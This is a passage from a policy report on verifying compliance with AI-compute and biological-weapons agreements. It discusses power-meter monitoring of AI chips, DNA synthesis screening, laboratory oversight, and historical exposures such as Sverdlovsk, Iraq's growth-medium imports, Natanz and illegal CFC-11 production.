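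Energy storage could remove the rhythm by supplying power while the chips compute and recharging while they exchange results. Operators may install it for lawful reasons. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes proposals to smooth the load with storage or by controlling the chips' power millisecond by millisecond. According to Cheerla, the American utility Southern Company already limits a data center's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, a range that includes every frequency the tracker covers. Swings below that limit might still be detectable, but a verifier could no longer treat a smooth load as suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge at the same rhythm. If the storage were inside the racks, the meters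 would have to be there too.

### How much hidden work fits within the uncertainty

A site may have permission to train small models, in which case finding a rhythm does not reveal a violation. The verifier needs to know how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, also released in October, calculated how well a power meter could answer that. They assumed a perfect meter and used only the total energy:

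energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The overhead is what the machine draws regardless of how much it computes. The meter gives only the total, which many combinations of operation count, energy per operation and overhead can produce. On an A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number, and by a further factor of almost two with the data. A cheat can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

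Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out, divided by the most declared work the machine could have done in the same time. If β is 0.5, the hidden work could equal half the machine's capacity. Two things limit it: the energy that the cheat can save and the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the machine's capacity, their measurements give

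β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

More declared work provides more cover for hidden work but leaves less time for it. The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. They can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound because it assumes that everything favors the cheat at once. To find a lower bound, Kimpson and colleagues ran honest and cheating jobs that used nearly the same energy. The cheating job passed as honest while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16, so total energy alone is a weak check.

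Extra information or assumptions lower the upper bound. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the parts of an AI model that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 0.071 |
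| The chip was already in use, which narrows the range of possible overhead | 0.059 |

The verifier in this case could not lower the bound to 0.059. Rerunning the declared work requires code and data that the operator refuses to share, unless the two sides agree on a neutral data center or another protected way to do it. The verifier must also know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking it from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about how the operator would cheat.

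Even a bound of 0.059 could be too high for a strict agreement. If it applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could equal that of 590 chips at full speed, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. But Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s with the chips' own energy counters, and they have not worked out how to extend the bound to a whole building.

The two October papers reach such different conclusions because they use the meter's readings to answer different questions. The rhythm test uses moment-to-moment changes in power to identify the kind of work a site is doing, while the energy calculation uses only the total to estimate how much work it is doing. A site hiding a training run could match the expected total and still be exposed by the rhythm of its power use. A forbidden inference service of any size would pass the rhythm test because its power use has no steady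 beat. Neither method can reliably measure the size of a training run at a site that is allowed to do some training.

### Comparing the power with the declaration

The meter can also check whether a chip is doing what its owner declared, as Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Kimpson tested this approach in November on a single H200 (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). He recorded the chip's current during permitted work, then built a monitor that flags anything that looks different from that work. The monitor needed no examples of training workloads. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

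An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. The test used one small model and a short list of permitted tasks, whereas a commercial site would have to declare and record far more.

The method's weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the verifier leaves a permitted task out of the recording, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever the chip performs it, which at least reveals the problem. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal and later raise no alarm. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and sometimes run known training on the chip to confirm that the monitor still detects it. Both require more access than a meter on the power supply.

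## Signs of laboratory activity that outsiders can check

Work in a microbiology laboratory has no regular pattern of power use that a meter could detect, and no single input is as necessary to it as chips are to AI. The equipment is common, microbes multiply, and the same work may serve defense or attack. Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the center of the American biological weapons program, has far more capacity today than it did then. Stiefel and colleagues cite it to show that capacity alone is not evidence of a weapons program.

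Outsiders look for activity that doesn't fit what a laboratory says it does. Stiefel and colleagues suggest working out what ordinary research looks like in many kinds of records, then flagging departures from it. They report no tests of how well this works.

### Papers, people and money

Scientists' careers depend on publishing, and inventors have to describe their inventions to get patents. Papers and patents therefore reveal a lot about who is working with whom and on what. An analyst might notice that a civilian institute has started writing papers with a military one, or that its research has drifted from its stated purpose.

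Conclusions are harder to draw when a laboratory stops publishing. Suppose a research group publishes two papers a year on average, at random times. The chance that it publishes nothing for two years is e^(−4), or about 2 percent. If analysts followed 5,000 such groups, about 90 would publish nothing for two years by chance alone, and retirements, lost grants and commercial secrecy would add more. A secret project could also let its staff keep publishing harmless work. Silence is therefore more informative when a laboratory is already under suspicion, or when several specialists in one subject stop publishing at once, than when analysts use it to search the whole world for secret projects.

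Staff can be evidence of capability. According to Stiefel and colleagues, al-Qaeda had the resources for a biological weapons program but lacked the knowledge, so it had to seek out experts. A government can usually find them in its own universities and drug companies, and moving them to a new project attracts less attention than searching for them elsewhere. Funding is easy to follow where agencies publish their grants, but a military budget may give only a total.

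### High-containment buildings

Satellite images of a laboratory under construction can suggest what level of containment it will have. The best-known recent example is Sergiev Posad-6, a military virus laboratory near Moscow where Soviet researchers turned smallpox and Ebola into weapons. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that satellite images showed ten new buildings being built there. They totaled more than 250,000 square feet (23,000 square meters), according to the Lowy Institute, and several looked like laboratories for extremely dangerous pathogens. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said the expansion "rang a lot of alarms" (Portside's *Sunday Science*). Russia says it is modernizing the laboratories to develop defenses against biological weapons.

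The images show that Russia is expanding the site, but not whether the work is offensive or defensive, since both kinds of research need the same containment. The US State Department had concluded months earlier that Russia has an offensive program, but it published few of the details behind that judgment. Analysts knew where to look because the site's history was public.

Global BioLabs, a project of King's College London and George Mason University, maps the world's known laboratories at the highest biosafety level. In 2023 it counted 51 in operation, 3 under construction and 15 planned, in 27 countries. The map lets anyone check whether a government has declared its known laboratories, but it relies on public information, so it would miss a secret one. A secret laboratory would also be hard to spot by its size. In 2021 the project found that half of the laboratories whose size it knew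 covered less than 200 square meters, about a tenth the size of a building that would house 10,000 H100 chips.

### Trade in equipment and supplies

Customs offices sort goods by an international code that includes a category for microbial growth medium, and a United Nations database publishes the national totals. Import documents for growth medium helped UN inspectors expose Iraq's weapons program in 1995, but those documents covered particular shipments, and the database doesn't list shipments, buyers or purposes. If a secret program bought one-thousandth of a country's growth medium, the purchase would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in the drug industry's purchases. Many equipment categories are also too broad to identify a particular machine.

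Export license applications describe the item and the customer, but governments generally keep them confidential and publish only summaries. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, SIPRI, 2026) found that general-purpose AI assistants often misjudged whether an item needed a license, because control lists contain layers of conditions and exceptions. AI models have improved since, but even one that classified every item correctly could not show what a buyer does with a fermenter after delivery. A country that makes its own equipment does not need a foreign license.

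### Orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is the closest thing biology has to the AI chip. A researcher sends a company a sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a comparison of more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising. Each order identifies the customer and the sequence, which reveals far more about the purpose than an order for pipettes does. But the market is much less concentrated than chipmaking. About 200 companies supply gene-length DNA, with 33 percent of them in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. A laboratory that already has a natural pathogen also may not need to order any DNA.

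DNA companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most of this screening still depends on voluntary cooperation. Verifiers could also compare a laboratory's DNA orders with its stated research, but companies rarely share their order records.

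Outsiders can test the screening by placing orders themselves. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name and a London house address in 2006 to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome, chosen with scientists' advice to be as safe as possible. IFP reports that in 2025 its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office without being asked any questions.

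A larger test found that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments that together were enough to generate the 1918 influenza virus. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) say this happened because no supplier could see what the others were sending. IFP says that experts hotly debated the methods of a 2025 study of the industry, but that several unpublished tests also found the industry's screening inadequate.

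These failures are consistent with an estimate, cited by Baum and colleagues, that members of the main industry consortium voluntarily screen 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. That figure measures the amount of DNA rather than the share of companies, and a determined buyer needs only one careless company. IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030. In its model, going from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only above 50 to 60 percent. The model assumes that buyers can't easily tell which companies screen. That assumption conflicts with verification, because a public list of compliant companies would reassure other governments but also show buyers which companies to avoid.

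AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses how Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening systems on such designs. They used more than 76,000 sequences derived from 72 dangerous proteins, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*. After some vendors improved their software, the systems caught about 97 percent of the variants that might work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the other 3 percent would have been dangerous.

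Screening also has to avoid false alarms, because experts must review each one. Baum and colleagues built SecureDNA, a free system that cuts sequences into short pieces and looks for exact matches. Let β be the pieces found in controlled sequences, β′ variants of them that would probably still work, and α the pieces found in harmless sequences. The system searches for

(β ∪ β′) ∖ α

which means everything in β or β′ that is not also in α. Removing α prevents the system from flagging a harmless gene that happens to share a piece with a pathogen. Baum and colleagues report very few false alarms among 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

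SecureDNA encrypts the orders, so the database's operator learns little more than whether they contain a match. It then gives the supplier a signed and dated proof of screening. A foreign verifier could use these proofs, without reading any orders, to check that a company screens them. The proofs would not cover DNA that the company made without submitting the sequence, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that software alone cannot stop a dishonest supplier and that governments can make any DNA they want themselves. Screening is therefore mainly an obstacle to terrorists and other private groups, and would rarely expose a state program.

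### The law on DNA screening in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, which takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software, and flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy also requires benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse unauthorized jobs.

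The policy does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money. A Senate bill introduced in January would require all gene synthesis providers to screen, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand are working on their own rules. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, the main legal control in most countries is still export law, which penalizes a supplier only for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a license.

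American rules may still spread to other countries through trade. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP knows of a German supplier that has already improved its screening because customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

It is unclear how long screening will remain effective. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from the funder Sentinel Bio, that many current screening methods may be inadequate against AI agents unless developers improve them. They have found nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. They remain optimistic but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

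### Looking for the organism itself

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can directly detect unexpected organisms, whereas a standard laboratory test detects one known pathogen. Public health agencies already sequence wastewater to track diseases. But a dangerous organism may be extremely rare in the sample. If it accounts for one in ten million fragments, reading a million fragments has about a 10 percent chance of including it, while reading a billion would find it about 100 times.

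Analysts then have to recognize that somebody engineered the organism. In a blinded test, a program called GUARDIAN detected inserted DNA in 13 kinds of organisms with few false alarms. In a 2020 competition, entrants used other programs to identify which laboratory had designed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. The best program ranked the right laboratory first more than 80 percent of the time and in its top ten about 95 percent of the time.

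Those plasmids came from a public collection to which laboratories had contributed their designs. A secret laboratory would not have contributed any, so the program would have nothing to compare that laboratory's work with. A natural strain grown in large amounts contains no engineering to detect. Many engineered organisms are also legal, so finding one near a university proves little.

The greatest limitation of wastewater sequencing is that a well-run high-containment laboratory sterilizes its waste. Sequencing is therefore much better at detecting an infection after an accident or attack than at detecting work inside the building. Inspectors could learn more from dust, drains and equipment in the laboratory, but they would need access to it.

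### Records that laboratories already keep

Modern laboratories use software that logs when staff enter a room, remove a sample or use a piece of equipment. These records could help inspectors check what happened between visits. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI could learn a laboratory's normal pattern and flag departures from it, such as unusually frequent withdrawals from a freezer or more chemicals than an approved experiment needs. Drug manufacturers already use similar methods to detect faults and irregularities. Inspectors with only a few days and thousands of entries could use the flags to choose which records to examine first, though the flags would not establish whether a laboratory had broken a rule.

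Smith and colleagues also propose entering hashes of selected records, such as the amount of material a laboratory says it has destroyed, in a shared ledger like the one they suggest for declarations. The scientific details could stay in the laboratory's own system. This would prevent staff from secretly changing the records before an inspection, but not from entering a false amount in the first place or working in a room that has no digital records.

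There is little public evidence that laboratories use either tool for oversight, and vendors may have announced more than customers have installed. The American drug regulator ran a pilot program in which companies demonstrated six systems for tracing medicines. But Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, a shared ledger for shipping, because too few companies joined. Laboratories would probably need a legal duty or some other strong incentive to take part.

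### Citizens, volunteers and the origin of COVID-19

In the early 2010s the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of civil society groups, published the BioWeapons Monitor. Researchers compiled public information about laboratories, biodefense programs and disease outbreaks in their own countries. The results were public, unlike most of the confidence-building measure (CBM) returns that governments submit. But the researchers depended on what governments and scientists had chosen to publish, and had no right to visit laboratories.

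The search for the origin of COVID-19 led to a much larger open-source investigation. Starting in 2020, volunteers, many from an online group called DRASTIC, searched Chinese theses, databases and old web pages for information about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They traced RaTG13, then the closest known relative of the pandemic virus, to a mine where six workers had developed severe pneumonia in 2012 and three had died. The institute later confirmed the link. The volunteers also found that the institute's virus database had gone offline in September 2019. In 2021 they published an American grant proposal from 2018 to engineer bat coronaviruses. The proposal, which had been rejected, included the institute as a partner.

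Other researchers used public data to investigate the Huanan market in Wuhan. They found that the earliest known patients lived unusually close to the market, even those with no known connection to it. They also documented the sale of live wild animals there. In 2023 they found genetic material from raccoon dogs in market swabs that had tested positive for the virus, which raccoon dogs can catch.

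Neither line of inquiry settled the question. Nobody has shown that the institute had the pandemic virus or its direct ancestor before the outbreak, or found an infected animal from the market. A swab containing both the virus and raccoon dog DNA doesn't prove that the animal was infected, since a sick person could have left the virus. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favored a jump from animals to people, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the records it requested. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. The volunteers uncovered documents that official investigations had missed or could not obtain, but deciding between the explanations would probably require laboratory notebooks, samples and medical records that remain in China.

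### A garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose coming through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, Harper found freezers, laboratory mice and people in lab coats. A company called Prestige Biotech was operating there without a license. Officials eventually found nearly 1,000 mice and containers labeled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite.

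Harper made the discovery while enforcing building rules, with the authority to follow up on something odd. None of the methods described so far led to it. Finding out what the laboratory had been doing took much longer, and some of that remains unknown. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) examined the labels but did not test the contents, and local authorities then destroyed the material. A congressional committee criticized the CDC for not testing, because some containers had no readable label. Prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with offenses involving misbranded test kits and false statements, not with making weapons.

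The case shows that ordinary fire, building and waste inspections can find laboratories that no national list includes. Their success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many similar laboratories remain undiscovered. A government hiding its own laboratory could give it the right permits or put it on a military base, which a town's code enforcement officer cannot enter.

### Watching for mirror bacteria

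A ban on creating mirror bacteria would be especially hard to verify because nobody has made one yet, so there are no past cases to learn from. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognize such bacteria and that natural predators might not keep them in check. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Zakaria and Naik note that nobody had previously seen the technology as such a large risk.

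A complete ban on mirror bacteria would avoid the usual problem of judging intent, because no purpose would be permitted. The earlier steps would still be ambiguous, because chemists have good reasons to make individual mirror molecules. For example, they are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

| What to watch | Who could watch it | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Large purchases of mirror-image building blocks | Chemical suppliers and customs offices | Drug companies may come to buy similar quantities, and a well-equipped laboratory could make its own |
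| Employers that recruit both mirror-molecule chemists and specialists in building artificial cells | Colleagues, funders and whistleblower programs | AI and automated laboratories may reduce the need for specialists |
| Major steps toward an artificial cell or a mirror version of a cell's machinery | Journals, funders and other scientists | A secret project would not publish its results |

These signs should be easier to interpret than purchases for ordinary microbiology because the field is small. If a laboratory bought unusual amounts of mirror molecules, hired both kinds of specialists and stopped publishing, there would be few innocent explanations. But suppliers would need to keep records and share them with someone who could see the whole pattern. Funders could refuse to support work aimed at making a mirror bacterium, though this would have little effect on a military program with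 its own budget.

In 2024, the scientists who issued the warning thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. That would leave until the mid-2030s to set up monitoring, but AI may have shortened the time since then. Monitoring of purchases and specialists would have to succeed before anyone created the first mirror bacterium. After that, a laboratory could grow more from a sample and would no longer need the suppliers or most of the specialists.

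## What has exposed covert violations in the past

Nobody has had to detect a mirror bacteria project, but governments and companies have secretly broken other agreements, and outsiders have sometimes found out. Four cases are well documented publicly: the Soviet biological weapons program, Iraq's much smaller one, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and Chinese factories that kept making a banned gas. The first warning came from a different kind of source in each case, and none of these warnings was enough to prove a violation.

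### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC and then expanded its germ weapons work. From about 1973, much of that work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them. American satellites had photographed some suspicious plants by the mid-1970s, but a vaccine plant would have looked much the same.

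A stronger warning came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Urals, where anthrax killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. American agencies believed spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city, while Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

The Soviet explanation had some support. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city died of it that spring. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented their account in the United States, describing 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin cases. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his future co-authors heard them and thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence.

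Meselson's team could not study the outbreak on site until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used gravestones, interviews with families and survivors, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate their relatives. Local pathologists also still had notes on 42 autopsies. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reports that all 42 bodies showed the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes, while only nine had inflamed lymph nodes around the intestines.

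The team then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. This placed 60 of them in a narrow zone about 4 km long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five victims who lived and worked outside the zone had attended reserve training at an army base inside it, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day. During the rest of April, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.

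The map proved that the spores came from the military facility, but Meselson and colleagues acknowledged that it could not show what the staff there had been doing. They estimated that the release was probably less than a gram and could have been as small as a few milligrams. That amount could escape from vaccine research as well as from a weapons plant. Officials at the facility said they had been working on a vaccine.

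### Two defectors and a leak rate

People who had worked in the program revealed its purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a large offensive program. The British and American governments raised this privately with Moscow, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms, but they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including chambers for testing explosive devices.

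Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head and one of the hosts of the 1991 visit, left for the United States and gave a much fuller account. He also explained the Sverdlovsk accident, which Infection Control Today attributes to a faulty filter at a plant that produced spores. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits defectors with exposing the program.

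The case allows a rough estimate of how often insiders report. Alibek put Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000. If that many people kept the secret for 16 years, from 1973 to 1989, there was one decisive defection in 480,000 person-years, or about 2 reports per million people per year. This is close to the rate of 4 per million that Grimes derived from American scandals. At 2 per million, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have a 0.4 percent chance of coming out within two years.

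This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The staff figure comes from one former official, and Alibek put the whole program, including military laboratories and other ministries, at about 60,000 people, which would halve the rate. But Biopreparat started small, so the average staff over the period may have been closer to 15,000, which would double the rate. Many employees made real medicines or knew only their own task. If 3,000 of the 30,000 understood the purpose, the rate among them was about 20 per million.

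Even with an exact headcount, a single event gives only a rough estimate of a rate. For a first defection after 480,000 person-years, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 8 defections per million person-years. The estimate also leaves out less influential reports. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that the military had kept its germ weapons program despite the treaty. He had not worked in the program and could not say where to look, and his account had much less effect than Pasechnik's.

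### Seventeen missing tonnes in Iraq

Iraq restarted its biological weapons program in 1985, probably with no more than a few hundred people. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up such weapons and admit inspectors. Iraq admitted to some research but denied having produced any weapons. Inspectors repeatedly visited Al Hakam, the program's main production plant, but Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed.

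The inspectors discredited Iraq's story by checking its purchases. With help from Israeli intelligence and the suppliers' own records, they found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, mostly in 1988. Iraqi hospitals, which used it to grow bacteria from patients' samples, needed less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries. The inspectors could account for only about 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to regional hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it. But Iraq had bought the medium in large drums, and hospitals buy small packs because the powder spoils once opened.

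The inspectors reported the gap to the Security Council in April 1995. On July 1, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but it still denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Within days, before Kamel had given the inspectors any information, Iraq admitted to filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and it led inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes of weapons documents were stacked. His defection prompted these disclosures because the government assumed he would tell the inspectors what he knew.

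Growth medium was a good clue only because lawful demand for it in Iraq was so small. The defection is also hard to generalize from. At the Soviet rate, 300 people would have had about a 0.6 percent chance of producing a decisive report in ten years, yet Kamel, one of Iraq's most senior officials, defected, largely because of a feud within the ruling family. He also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. That was essentially true, but the absence of weapons is hard to prove, and his statement did not prevent the war in 2003.

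### Who found Natanz?

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group located Natanz correctly but thought the plant would make reactor fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, published satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, beside underground halls meant for about 50,000.

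Construction had been under way for about two years. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a violation, because Iran's arrangement with the IAEA required it to submit the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The visit led inspectors to clearer breaches, including Iran's failure to report uranium it imported in 1991. Swabs from Iranian equipment contained traces of enriched uranium, and Iran eventually admitted to testing centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. If the agreement had required states to declare such sites before breaking ground, the press conference itself would have been an allegation of a violation.

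The exile group said its own network inside Iran had found the site. Later accounts, including one in *The New Yorker* in 2006, said Israeli intelligence had supplied the information, and American officials have said they were already watching Natanz. No published evidence settles the question. The case supports whistleblower programs if someone at the site talked, but if an intelligence service found the site and released the information through the exiles, it mainly shows the value of satellites and spies.

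The group was far from neutral, and some of its other claims about Iran did not hold up. This claim held up because it named a place that anyone could check in satellite images.

### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required the world to stop making the gas CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used it to blow bubbles into insulating foam. By 2006 governments were reporting almost no production, but old foam kept leaking the gas, so some emissions were lawful and expected.

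Scientists can work out the world's total emissions without visiting a factory. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, where sunlight destroys about one part in 57.5 each year. The yearly emissions therefore satisfy

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount in the air ÷ 57.5

Around 2016 the air held roughly 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, of which about 94,000 tonnes should have broken down in a year. The total fell by only about 24,000 tonnes, so people must have released about 70,000. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used a more detailed model and reported emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year, which was 13,000 (±5,000) more than the average for 2002 to 2012.

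Montzka and colleagues considered innocent explanations but concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Their simulations suggested that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere, which could have slowed the gas's destruction, might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But circulation alone could not explain why the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 percent. Faster leaks from old foam were also unlikely, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. At an observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 had begun to arrive with other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

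Others then looked for the factories. Within six weeks, Buckley and Fountain had used interviews, documents and advertisements to trace much of the gas to Chinese foam makers and their suppliers (*In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China*, 2018). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a private campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese companies through online trading platforms. Of the 21 that answered, 18 admitted to using CFC-11 (Caixin, *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence*, 2019). Traders told the group that most of the country's foam industry used it because it was cheaper and worked better (Environmental Investigation Agency, *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*). The group later had foam from three companies tested, and all the samples contained the gas.

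Official inspectors in China found CFC-11 at only 10 of the 1,172 companies they searched. This contradicts the campaigners' result less than it seems to. The campaigners did not choose companies at random, and a salesperson may exaggerate to win an order, but workers at one factory told the campaigners that it received warnings of inspections and hid its materials beforehand. Local authorities had already established in 2015 that one company in Shandong province had made more than 1,000 tons of CFC-11 in less than a year. Nobody outside China seems to have recognized this as part of a global problem until the atmospheric measurements appeared.

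In May 2019 a second team of scientists traced the gas upwind using stations in eastern Asia, which pick up plumes of polluted air before they disperse. UC San Diego reports that the team located a large fraction of the new emissions in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The method could not identify individual factories.

China's environment ministry continued to dispute the scale. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, argued in Caixin that 7,000 tons of extra emissions would mean using tens of thousands of tons a year, more than the market could plausibly absorb. The total would be about 70,000 tons if only a tenth of the gas escaped early on. But NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, reports that the amount stored in eastern China's foam and other products grew by about 75,000 tonnes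 between the years before 2013 and 2019. Together with the extra emissions, that suggests production of around 20,000 tonnes a year, which is still large but more plausible.

After the disclosures, emissions fell quickly. The table gives NOAA's estimates in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Region | 2008–2012 | Peak years, from 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

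Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the global decrease in CFC-11 emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has identified where the rest occurred, because large parts of the world are too far from any monitoring station. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, think the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of the timely reports and China's response to them.

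### The violations nobody finds

All four cases, like the scandals behind Grimes's leak rate, are known only because somebody exposed them. They can show which methods have worked, but not how often violators succeed in hiding. The average time that known programs stayed secret is also distorted, because it leaves out any that are still secret. So is the leak rate, which would fall from 2 per million to 0.7 if two other programs as large as Biopreparat had each stayed secret for 16 years.

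A perfect detection record can be weak evidence that a verification system works. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but they had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If the systems caught three out of three attempts, their true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The count would also leave out any attempt that neither the systems nor anyone else discovered.

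*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gets around this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them much more closely, whether or not they had committed fraud.

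Suppose that a share F of all companies commits fraud and that the usual chance of detection is d. Among ordinary companies, the share caught is d × F. If the extra scrutiny exposes every fraud among former Andersen clients, the share caught there is F. Dividing the first share by the second gives

d = share caught among ordinary companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients

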